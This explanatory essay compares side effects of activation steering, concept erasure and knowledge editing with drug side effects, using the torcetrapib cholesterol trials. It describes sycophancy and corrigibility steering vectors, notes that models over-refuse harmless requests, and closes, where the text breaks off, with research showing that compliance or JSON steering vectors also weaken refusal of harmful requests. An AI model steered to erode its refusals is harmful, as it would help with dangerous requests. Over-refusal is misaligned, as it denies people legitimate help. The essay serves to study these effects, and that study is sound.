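# Off-target effects of activation steering and model editing, compared with drug side effects

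## What the interventions change, and what counts as an off-target effect

Activation steering, concept erasure and knowledge editing change a trained language model's behavior by intervening at one chosen point in its internals. Researchers use them to make a model more or less agreeable, remove information about gender from its computations, or replace an outdated fact, all without retraining the model. Each intervention has a target, which is the direction or stored fact it is meant to act on, but researchers have found that all three techniques change other things as well. Drugs present the same problem, because they also act on a chosen molecule inside a system that nobody fully understands. Pharmacologists have a nearly settled distinction between harms caused by hitting the target and harms caused by hitting something else.

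### Activations, directions and steering vectors

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. The field calls this running total the residual stream, as does *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

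If each list held only two numbers, one could draw every activation as a point on a sheet of paper. With several thousand numbers, the points lie in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the activation space, but the geometry works the same way. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change to the numbers, such as raising some and lowering others.

Directions matter because many concepts seem to correspond to one, with activations lying further along it when the concept is more strongly present in the text. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) separates a weak version, that some concepts work this way, from a strong version, that all of them do, and reports that researchers have already shown the strong version to be false for some models. Steering needs only the weak version, and the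 success of steering is part of the evidence for that version.

To find the direction for a given behaviour, most researchers take a difference of means, which *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still calls the standard recipe. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with the concept "code safety". They run one set of safe prompts and one set of malicious prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer. Then they average each set, which gives a mean μ₊ for the safe prompts and a mean μ₋ for the malicious ones, and subtract:

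v = μ₊ − μ₋

The result v is the steering vector. To steer, one adds a multiple of it to the model's activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, analogous to a drug's dose. A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and setting α to 0 restores the model's normal behavior because steering leaves its weights unchanged.

A steering vector's effects depend heavily on the prompts used to build it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The researchers ran each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and averaged the difference in activations over many questions. The two versions differ only in the last letter,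 so the subtraction removes what their activations have in common and leaves the differences. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations always separate by letter as well as by behaviour, so if the wanted answer were always A, the vector would point partly towards the letter A.

The method can work very well, but not always, so even its intended effect needs checking. When Llama 2 7B was asked about eating only dessert at every meal, it called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added (sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear) and explained why it was unhealthy with the vector subtracted. In the larger 13B model, adding a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 fresh questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But on the same kind of test in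 the same model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56.

### Erasing a concept, editing a fact

Concept erasure removes the information that encodes one concept from a model's activations or weights. Suppose a company wants a model to sort job applications without regard to the applicant's gender. A researcher finds the direction u that a simple classifier can use to tell gender, scales it to length 1, and sets each activation's component along it to zero: h′ = h − (h·u)u. The inner product h·u measures how far h lies along u. After erasure, the classifier gets the same value, zero, for every applicant. More elaborate methods remove several directions at once or build the removal into the weights. Erasure subtracts a different amount from each activation, depending on how much of the concept was there, whereas steering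 adds the same vector to every activation.

A knowledge edit changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that each layer uses to compute its output. The aim is to alter one stored fact and nothing else, so that a model which used to complete "The Eiffel Tower stands in" with "Paris" now completes it with "Rome", but still puts the Louvre in Paris. In the simplest version, a researcher finds the activation k that represents "the Eiffel Tower" at some layer and changes that layer's weights just enough to shift the output for k by d, towards Rome. Because the same weights process every other activation at that layer, the smallest change that achieves this also shifts the output for another activation m by d multiplied by (m·k)/(k·k), which is zero only if m is at right angles to k. Researchers who study knowledge edits use "locality" to mean success at leaving other facts unchanged.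 The more general term is specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only what it was meant to change.

### Harm from the target and harm from elsewhere

A side effect is any effect other than the intended one, however it arises. Side effects often occur even when a drug reaches the right organ or a steering vector points in the right direction.

The older hay-fever tablets, the first-generation antihistamines, show both possibilities. They relieve allergy by switching off the H1 receptor, a protein on the surface of cells through which histamine acts. Histamine also keeps people awake through H1 receptors in the brain. *Pharmacology of Antihistamines* (Church and Church, 2011) explains that the older drugs pass from the blood into the brain and switch off H1 receptors there too, so the drowsiness comes from the same action on the same receptor as the relief. These tablets can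 also cause a dry mouth, which *H1 Antihistamines* lists as an antimuscarinic effect because it comes from the drug blocking muscarinic receptors, which respond to a different chemical messenger.

Drowsiness is an on-target effect here because it results from the change to the target. On-target effects can be wanted or unwanted. Dry mouth is an off-target effect, which means it occurs because the intervention also changed something other than its target. Both are side effects, but a drug designer has to distinguish them because their remedies differ. Newer antihistamines cause little or no drowsiness because they hardly enter the brain, and they spare the muscarinic receptors because they bind to H1 much more selectively. Greater selectivity alone would not have reduced the drowsiness, because it comes from blocking H1 itself.

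Guengerich argues in *Mechanisms of Drug Toxicity and Relevance to Pharmaceutical Development* that on-target harm is in principle harder to deal with than off-target harm, because every compound aimed at the same target will share it. Sometimes the only solution is to choose another target. Among 88 drug candidates with toxicity problems at two companies between 1993 and 2006, 28 per cent had toxicity that came from the target itself.

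Definitions of "on-target" vary. Guengerich counts muscle damage from statins as on-target because these cholesterol drugs block the same enzyme in muscle that they are meant to block in the liver. Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, start from a similar definition but count harms as on-target only when they exaggerate the wanted effect, such as bleeding from too much of the blood thinner warfarin. The glossary *Medicinal polypharmacology* limits "on-target effect" to the intended effect. Guengerich's broader definition is more useful for comparing drugs with models because it classifies effects by mechanism, whether or not anyone wanted them.

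These pharmacologists were not writing about language models, so applying their terms to steering is a rough analogy. Suppose a vector for agreeableness makes a model friendlier, and the friendlier model also agrees with false statements. That effect would be on-target, because agreeing is what agreeableness does. If the same vector made the model drift into French because most of the agreeable examples happened to be in French, that effect would be off-target, and a better set of examples would fix it. Work on steering sometimes uses the word differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, call every token outside the target concept "off-target", regardless of the mechanism that changed its probability.

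Patients and users ultimately care about the net effect, which is the total change in the outcome that matters, through all the routes by which the intervention acts. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that form clots. *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer* attributes a doubled risk of bleeding in the upper gut at low daily doses largely to the same loss of platelet function. Knowing this mechanism isn't enough to tell whether aspirin does a given person more good than harm, because that depends on how likely the person was to have a heart attack or a bleed before taking it.

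### A small example of overlap

Two dimensions are enough to see how a push meant for one behaviour reaches another. Let the steering vector be v = (1, 0). It has length 1, so that α alone sets the size of the push, a convention that *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) also adopts. Let the strength of a second behaviour depend on how far the activation lies along r = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. Start from the activation h = (2, 1) and steer with α = 3:

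| | Activation | Intended readout (along v) | Other readout (along r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| After | (5, 1) | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |
| Change | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 |

Adding αv changes the second readout by α(v·r), here 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, whatever the starting activation. A readout stays the same only if its direction is at right angles to v. Erasure also changes the second readout because r overlaps with v. Removing the v component from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the second readout falls from 2.0 to 0.8.

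Whether the 1.8 is on-target or off-target depends on why the two readouts move together, which the arithmetic doesn't show. Suppose v stands for agreeableness and r for praising the user's work. If the model praises people partly because it is in an agreeable mode, the extra praise is an on-target effect. If the two directions merely happen to lie close together, the extra praise is off-target, and a different steering vector can avoid it. The vector (0.8, −0.6) with α = 3.75 moves the intended readout by the same 3 and leaves the other unchanged. This requires a larger push, which may affect some third direction. It may also fail to prevent the extra praise in the on-target case, since later layers can still produce praise from the agreeableness.

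### Why overlap is to be expected

A model may be unable to avoid this problem by keeping its concepts at right angles to each other. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a language model plausibly has to represent many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

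This is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. For example, if five features are arrows of length 1 in a regular pentagon, a push of 3 along one arrow moves the readouts of its two neighbours by about 0.9 each and those of the two far arrows by about −2.4 each. In large models, any single overlap can be small, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but there are very many overlaps. Such overlap is usually called interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a nonzero inner product between two feature directions.

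Elhage and colleagues also explain that a network can tolerate interference because rare features seldom occur together and the network's non-linear steps can filter out small amounts of noise. Steering may upset both conditions. The method of Panickssery and colleagues adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whether or not the concept is relevant there, and at a strength the experimenter chooses. This concern is an inference from toy networks, though, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their results carries over to real ones. Sharkey and colleagues regard it as open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only a useful way of thinking. Superposition therefore gives good reason to expect side effects but is little help in predicting which ones will appear or how large they will be.

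The off-target effects a study can detect depend on what it measures. Panickssery and colleagues gave their steered models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and found no significant change in performance. This is evidence against a broad loss of knowledge, but the exam does not test whether the same vectors made the models more likely to help with a harmful request.

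The formula α(v·r) is not enough to compute an intervention's net effect in advance, because nobody has a list of every direction that matters and the layers above the intervention transform the shift before it reaches the output. We can still use mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring what an intervention will do from the mechanisms it acts on, without directly testing the outcome. But knowing what an intervention does to its target may not tell us its net effect. The heart drug torcetrapib, for example, acted on its target as its designers intended but increased the number of deaths.

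## Torcetrapib: a drug that hit its target and raised deaths

Torcetrapib was a pill that Pfizer developed to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL ("good") cholesterol. In a trial of 15,067 people, it raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent, but the people who took it had more cardiovascular events and more deaths than those who took a placebo. Researchers later showed that one of its harmful effects, a rise in blood pressure, was unrelated to its target. They argued for much longer about the rest of the failure, because one trial of one drug couldn't show whether the problem was torcetrapib itself or the idea of preventing heart attacks by raising HDL cholesterol.

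### The reasoning behind the drug

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so the body carries it in particles made of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) takes cholesterol to the tissues, and some of it builds up as plaques in artery walls. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) picks up surplus cholesterol and takes it back towards the liver. Torcetrapib targeted cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which the liver makes. CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and related particles, and moves other fats the opposite way.

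The case for the drug had four links:

1. Torcetrapib blocks CETP.
2. Cholesterol then stays in HDL, so HDL cholesterol rises.
3. More HDL slows the build-up of plaque in the arteries.
4. People with less plaque have fewer heart attacks.

The evidence for the first two links was strong. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) describes an early study in healthy volunteers, in which the highest dose blocked more than 80 per cent of CETP activity and HDL rose by up to 90 per cent. In 1990, researchers in Japan had also reported on people with two faulty copies of the CETP gene, who had no measurable CETP, very high HDL and somewhat low LDL.

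Animal studies supported the third link. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, note that rats and mice lack CETP and naturally resist plaque, while mice given the CETP gene become prone to it. Rabbits have plenty of CETP and develop plaque easily on a fatty diet. Blocking CETP in rabbits with torcetrapib, with a vaccine or by interfering with the gene's messenger RNA reduced the plaque. (Kastelein is chief scientific officer of the company that makes a later CETP inhibitor.) But rabbits have about three times as much CETP activity as humans and 15 per cent as much HDL (Sviridov, 2014, in *High-Density Lipoprotein*), so the same drug may affect the two species differently.

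The evidence linking HDL to heart attacks in people was correlational. The Framingham Heart Study and several other large studies found that people with more HDL had less heart disease. According to Armitage and colleagues, an extra 15 mg/dl is associated with a 22 per cent lower risk. Such studies can't show whether HDL protects the heart or accompanies something else that does. HDL cholesterol was a surrogate endpoint, a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters. Cardiologists had already seen a surrogate fail badly in CAST, a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

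An early warning about torcetrapib came in 2000, four years before the drug's large trial began, when Danish researchers published a study of about 10,000 people with common variants of the CETP gene. The variants were associated with clearly higher HDL but not with less heart disease. Later, larger genetic studies did find a lower risk, so the Danish result didn't refute the idea that blocking CETP could prevent heart disease, but it suggested that the benefit might be small.

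Pfizer started the large trial before it had evidence that the drug slowed arterial disease in people. The trials that measured arteries ran at the same time and reported after the large one had ended. In RADIANCE 1, 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol took torcetrapib or a placebo on top of a statin, the standard type of LDL-lowering drug. After two years HDL had risen by 52 per cent, but the walls of the neck arteries were no thinner overall, and in one of the arteries they had thickened slightly more with torcetrapib. RADIANCE 2, with 752 patients, found no benefit either. Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, enrolled 1,188 patients with coronary disease and used ultrasound probes inside the arteries of the heart. HDL rose in this trial too, but the disease did not slow significantly.

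*Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that, in the ultrasound trial, plaque shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL rose most. This gives only limited support to the case for raising HDL, because patients were randomly assigned to receive torcetrapib but not to have a large HDL response. The strong responders may have been healthier or more diligent about taking their pills.

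### What the ILLUMINATE trial found

Between August 2004 and December 2005, the ILLUMINATE trial enrolled people aged 45 to 75 with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. They first took atorvastatin, a statin, for several weeks at whatever dose brought their LDL below 100 mg/dl. The investigators then randomly assigned them to add either 60 mg of torcetrapib a day or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

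The trial was meant to follow patients for about four and a half years. Pfizer stopped it after an interim count of 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group, according to MDedge. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the end date as 2 December 2006, with a median follow-up of 550 days.

At 12 months, HDL in the torcetrapib group was 72.1 per cent above its starting level and LDL was 24.9 per cent below. By the measures that the designers had chosen, the drug was a success. The outcomes were as follows:

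| | Torcetrapib + atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Death from any cause | 93 | 59 | 1.58 (1.14–2.19) |
| Cardiovascular death | 49 | 35 | |
| Death from another cause | 40 | 20 | |
| Change in systolic blood pressure | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg | |

The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) gives the split of deaths by cause, and Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gives the control group's blood pressure. A major cardiovascular event meant death from coronary heart disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for unstable angina. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1.25 means that events occurred with torcetrapib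 at 1.25 times the control group's rate.

Reviews sometimes confuse the two hazard ratios. Sviridov, for instance, gives 25 per cent as the increase in mortality, but that is the increase in cardiovascular events, while deaths rose by 58 per cent. In absolute terms, events rose by 1.2 percentage points and deaths by 0.4. In a trial with 500 people in each group, an increase of 0.4 points would mean two extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. Torcetrapib's good safety record in earlier, smaller studies therefore could not rule out an increase in deaths of this size.

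Blood tests gave a clue to the mechanism. In the torcetrapib group, sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose and potassium fell. Aldosterone is an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium, which raises blood pressure. The changes resembled a mild excess of aldosterone.

### Tracing the rise in blood pressure

Three lines of evidence suggest that torcetrapib did not raise blood pressure by blocking CETP. The drug raised blood pressure even in animals without CETP, at least one other CETP inhibitor did not raise it, and people born with less CETP did not appear to have higher blood pressure than other people.

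Torcetrapib raises blood pressure in rats, even though they lack its target, CETP. Sviridov, who is otherwise sceptical of explanations by toxicity, cites this experiment, by Forrest and colleagues in 2008, as clear proof of an off-target effect. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* describes the drug as a potent trigger of the release of the hormone aldosterone, and reports that tests of related molecules showed that a compound can have this effect without inhibiting CETP. Angiotensin, the body's own signal for releasing aldosterone, induced seven of the ten genes that torcetrapib induced most strongly, and did so in a similar way. Their initial effects differ, though, because angiotensin quickly raises calcium inside the cell and torcetrapib does not.

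In their large trials, the other CETP inhibitors raised systolic blood pressure only slightly, by 0.6 mm Hg with dalcetrapib, 0.7 with anacetrapib and 1.2 with evacetrapib. Armitage and colleagues conclude that all of these drugs probably raise it a little, so inhibiting CETP may itself have a small effect. That effect cannot explain a rise as large as torcetrapib's, because evacetrapib and anacetrapib raised HDL considerably more than torcetrapib did but raised blood pressure much less.

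The third test used Mendelian randomization, which compares people who carry a gene variant with people who don't. People inherit variants more or less at random, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. In *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021) took variants in and around the CETP gene that lower the amount of the protein and looked for other differences in the people who carry them. These variants don't have a drug's effects on other targets, so the method estimates what a perfectly selective CETP inhibitor would do.

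Lower CETP was associated with systolic pressure 0.21 mm Hg lower and HDL 0.23 mmol/l higher, about a quarter of the HDL rise that torcetrapib caused. If the effects scale in proportion, a selective drug as strong as torcetrapib should lower blood pressure by a little under 1 mm Hg. In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib instead raised it by 4.5 mm Hg compared with placebo.

The same method can reveal harm caused by acting on the intended target. Schmidt and colleagues found that lower CETP was associated with 31 per cent higher odds of age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease that damages central vision, and their analysis suggests that higher HDL is responsible. If they are right, this is an on-target effect, like the drowsiness caused by older antihistamines, and a more selective drug would not avoid it.

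This genetic evidence is limited because it reflects small, lifelong differences in CETP, whereas patients take a drug in late middle age, at a dose that changes CETP a great deal. But the evidence from rats, other drugs and genetics has different weaknesses in each case, and all of it indicates that inhibiting CETP did not cause the rise in blood pressure.

### From blood pressure to deaths

The American College of Cardiology reported that trial patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This fits poorly with the obvious explanation for the 34 extra deaths, which is that the off-target rise in blood pressure caused heart attacks and strokes.

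The blood salts fit better, since among patients on torcetrapib, the risk of death was greater in those whose potassium fell more or whose bicarbonate rose more. In an editorial on the trial, Rader (2007) took this as consistent with a causal role for aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure and also inflames blood vessels and impairs their lining. On this view, aldosterone could do damage that blood pressure readings don't detect. But the analysis was post hoc and grouped patients by how they responded to the drug, so it loses the protection of random assignment, as does the comparison of strong and weak HDL responders.

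It also doesn't explain the deaths from other causes, which doubled from 20 to 40. The torcetrapib group had more cancers and more infections. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* lists further effects of the drug, including increased production of the stress hormone cortisol and higher levels in artery walls of endothelin, which constricts arteries. Any of these might have contributed. The investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown, that there was evidence of an off-target effect, and that they couldn't rule out harm from CETP inhibition.

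*Drug Discovery Using Chemical Systems Biology* describes an attempt to explain the harm by computing how well three CETP inhibitors fit into proteins other than their target. The three had distinctly different patterns of fit across several receptors that help control aldosterone and blood pressure. This is a plausible reason why drugs with the same target differ in their side effects, but the researchers already knew which drug had raised blood pressure, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the harm.

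A more practical approach is to measure many proteins in the blood of a few patients. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* used stored samples from ILLUMINATE and found that a risk score built from blood proteins had already worsened after three months on torcetrapib. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) started with the 200 of 1,129 proteins whose levels had changed on the drug. The researchers set aside 70 that changes in blood fats could explain, and used Mendelian randomization on 95 of the rest to estimate how each would affect health.

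The results show that this kind of forecast is still hard. Six of the 95 proteins affected blood pressure, and the predicted direction of change matched the trial for four of them. Random guessing would get at least four of six right about a third of the time. One of the four was the enzyme PDE5A. Its level fell in people taking torcetrapib, and the genetics suggest that lower levels raise blood pressure and the risk of coronary disease. Yet sildenafil, which blocks the enzyme, lowers blood pressure. Brody and colleagues call this apparently paradoxical and attribute it to differences between tissues and between ways of measuring the gene's activity.

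They also note that analyses limited to CETP, the intended target, have failed to reproduce any of torcetrapib's adverse effects. This is expected if the harm was off-target. Even a complete understanding of CETP would not have shown how the adrenal glands would respond to this particular molecule.

### Was the drug bad, or the idea?

Many cardiologists blamed the failure on toxicity and still hoped that less toxic CETP inhibitors would work. Others thought that raising HDL would never have worked. Sviridov argued that toxicity could not be the main explanation, because it would have had to cancel an enormous benefit.

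He argues that the fall in LDL should have reduced mortality by 25 per cent and the rise in HDL by another 75 per cent. Mortality instead rose by 25 per cent, so he concludes that an off-target effect would have to account for 25 + 25 + 75 = 125 per cent extra mortality, which he calls highly unlikely.

Quite apart from the confusion of events with deaths, the sum is wrong, because risks multiply. Cutting a risk by 25 per cent and then cutting what is left by 75 per cent leaves 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19 per cent of the original. (Adding the two cuts would leave nothing, so torcetrapib should have abolished heart disease.) To get from there to the observed ratio of 1.25, toxicity would have to multiply the risk by

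1.25 / (0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 6.7

The argument therefore looks much stronger when the arithmetic is corrected, because adding 125 per cent to a risk multiplies it by only 2.25. Its weak point is the assumed benefit, a cut of 75 per cent, which is far more than the studies of HDL would support for this drug. Armitage and colleagues give the figures for a better estimate.

Patients in ILLUMINATE started with an average HDL of 49 mg/dl, so a rise of 72 per cent is about 35 mg/dl. If each additional 15 mg/dl is associated with a 22 per cent lower risk, 35 mg/dl is associated with a 44 per cent lower risk. Armitage and colleagues suggest that even if raising HDL does reduce risk, a trial lasting a few years might achieve about half of that reduction, or 22 per cent. The expected benefit from LDL is also smaller, because apolipoprotein B, a protein whose level reflects the number of LDL and related particles,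 fell by only 15 per cent. If LDL truly fell by 15 per cent, it fell by about 12 mg/dl. Statin trials found that a fall of 40 mg/dl cuts risk by about a quarter, so the expected cut is about 8 per cent.

| Assumption | Factor from LDL | Factor from HDL | Toxicity needed to reach 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sviridov's percentages | 0.75 | 0.25 | × 6.7 |
| HDL protects as much as the correlation suggests | 0.92 | 0.56 | × 2.4 |
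| HDL protects half as much | 0.92 | 0.78 | × 1.7 |
| HDL does nothing | 0.92 | 1 | × 1.4 |

Neither Sviridov nor Armitage and colleagues make this rough calculation. It treats the three effects as independent and ignores the delay before lower LDL brings its full benefit. But it shows that nearly all of the implausibility in Sviridov's argument comes from the 75 per cent figure. Toxicity that raises cardiovascular risk by 70 per cent would be severe, but not absurd for a drug that raised deaths by 58 per cent.

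The last row also matters because, even if Sviridov is right that raising HDL this way brings no benefit, the trial should have found a ratio a little below 1. It found 1.25, so toxicity is still needed to explain the harm even if the HDL hypothesis is rejected. Both explanations could be true.

Sviridov proposes that blocking CETP may raise HDL by keeping cholesterol in it, without speeding the cholesterol's return to the liver. In humans, he writes, CETP moves almost 90 per cent of the cholesterol returning to the liver into LDL and related particles, from which the liver takes it up. He cites studies in which torcetrapib did not change how much cholesterol people excreted. On this account, the lack of benefit is an on-target failure that every CETP inhibitor should share.

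ILLUMINATE could not separate the effect of blocking CETP from torcetrapib's off-target effects, because its ratio of 1.25 combines them. That required other drugs that block CETP but have different off-target effects.

### Three more drugs with the same target

Drug companies took three other CETP inhibitors through large outcome trials. Most of the figures below come from Armitage and colleagues, whose value for torcetrapib's effect on HDL is slightly lower than the trial's own:

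| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL | Apolipoprotein B | Systolic pressure | Hazard ratio, main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +70% | −15% | +5.4 mm Hg | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | +0.6 mm Hg | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | +1.2 mm Hg | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | +0.7 mm Hg | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

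None of the three later drugs increased cardiovascular events, which is strong evidence that torcetrapib's harm came from the compound. Before committing to its large trial, Merck tested anacetrapib in 1,623 patients in a study called DEFINE, designed to rule out the 25 per cent increase in events seen with torcetrapib. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk* (2010) reports a 94 per cent probability that anacetrapib had no such effect.

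Dalcetrapib is a weak inhibitor that raised HDL without changing LDL, so its trial comes closest to testing the effect of raising HDL alone. The trial enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, and the organisers stopped it after a median follow-up of 31 months because they saw no prospect of a benefit. Armitage and colleagues estimate that if raising HDL prevented cardiovascular events, the drug should have reduced them by about 11 per cent, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction that large. They still regard the trial as inconclusive because it was short and lipid changes may not help much in the months after a heart attack.

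Evacetrapib is stronger evidence against the HDL hypothesis. It raised HDL by about 60 mg/dl, a difference associated with roughly 60 per cent less coronary disease in the population. The trial would have detected even a quarter of that reduction, but after a little over two years the two groups had almost identical numbers of events. Armitage and colleagues expected the reduction in LDL alone to lower events by about 9 per cent. The corresponding ratio, 0.91, is at the edge of the trial's confidence interval, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit of this size. It is unclear whether a longer trial would have shown one.

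Anacetrapib finally produced a benefit. Over a median of 4.1 years, 10.8 per cent of patients on the drug had a heart attack, died of coronary disease or needed a procedure to reopen an artery, compared with 11.8 per cent on placebo. Almost all the difference appeared after the second year. Statin trials would predict a benefit of this size from the fall in LDL and related particles, so the doubling of HDL probably contributed little. Nurmohamed and colleagues cite longer follow-up that found a 20 per cent reduction in events. Merck still decided not to seek approval. The drug builds up in body fat, and doctors could detect it in some patients' blood years after the last dose.

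These trials also exposed a fault in how researchers had measured LDL. In REVEAL, the standard laboratory test showed a fall of 41 per cent, while a more laborious method that physically separates the particles showed 17 per cent. The usual formula for LDL relies on an assumption about which particles carry triglycerides, the fats that CETP exchanges for cholesterol. CETP inhibitors change which particles carry them, so the drugs probably distorted the measurement as well as lowering LDL. A forecast of the benefit based on the standard test would have assumed more than twice the LDL reduction that patients got.

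The genetic evidence mostly supports a larger role for LDL and related particles than for HDL. Nurmohamed and colleagues note that variants in other genes that raise HDL alone have shown no link with heart disease. In a study of more than 150,000 people in China, CETP variants raised HDL without lowering LDL, and carriers had no clear reduction in cardiovascular events. But when Schmidt and colleagues modelled both routes together, the protective effect of lower CETP appeared to act through HDL, with weaker evidence for apolipoprotein B. HDL cholesterol is also a total over several kinds of particle, some associated with more heart disease and some with less, so some part of HDL could still play a role.

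Results from the later drugs put the ratio for blocking CETP without torcetrapib's toxicity between 0.9 and 1, which implies that torcetrapib's off-target effects raised the risk of cardiovascular events by roughly 25 to 40 per cent. Toxicity therefore explains why the drug harmed people, as one side had argued, but those who doubted HDL were right that removing the toxicity would not bring a large benefit.

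### Obicetrapib and the PREVAIL trial

The newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, comes from Kastelein's company, NewAmsterdam Pharma. Its purpose has changed with the evidence, and the company now presents it mainly as a drug for lowering LDL, with the rise in HDL as a secondary effect. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports the company's figure of about a 41 per cent fall in LDL after 12 weeks of treatment.

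In September 2026 the European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol, alone and in combination with ezetimibe, another LDL-lowering drug. This was the drug's first approval anywhere. According to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), the approval requires the company to provide further evidence of efficacy, including the final results of PREVAIL, its cardiovascular outcomes trial. European patients can therefore receive a CETP inhibitor for its effect on a surrogate endpoint before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks. The surrogate this time is LDL, and the evidence that lowering LDL prevents heart attacks is far stronger than the evidence for raising HDL ever was.

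PREVAIL began in March 2022 and enrolled more than 9,500 people with cardiovascular disease. A result had seemed likely in late 2026, but in August 2026 the trial was still blinded, so NewAmsterdam did not know how the two groups compared. At that time, the company expected an independent committee to review the interim data in the first quarter of 2027. The trial will run to the end of 2027 unless that review leads to an early stop.

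The company is encouraged by an earlier trial, BROADWAY, in which patients on obicetrapib had 21 per cent fewer cardiovascular events over one year. That benefit appeared surprisingly fast, so the figure may well overstate the drug's effect. Anacetrapib had little effect in its first two years, and statins deliver only about half of their benefit in the first year.

Genetic support for a drug's target doesn't guarantee that the drug will work either. Genetic studies had long indicated that lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, is a cause of heart disease. Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients.

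PREVAIL should show whether obicetrapib does more good than harm. It can't by itself settle the argument over HDL, because the drug raises HDL and lowers LDL in the same patients. If cardiovascular events fall by no more than the drop in apolipoprotein B predicts, the result would fit the pattern of REVEAL. A much larger fall would give the HDL hypothesis its first real support from a CETP trial.

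## Steering for a harmless purpose that weakens refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training often makes them refuse harmless ones too. A model may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, for example. A simple remedy is to add a steering vector that makes the model more likely to answer. Like torcetrapib, such vectors did well on the measure their designers had chosen, but in 2026 several groups of researchers reported that they also make models more likely to help with harmful requests. Even a vector for formatting answers as data can have this effect.

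### Two useful vectors and what they cost

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built two vectors of the kind a developer might want. They made the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The other vector makes a model reply in JSON, a format that other software can read. It came from comparing activations for the same request with and without an instruction to use JSON. Both vectors worked as intended on three open models:

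| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
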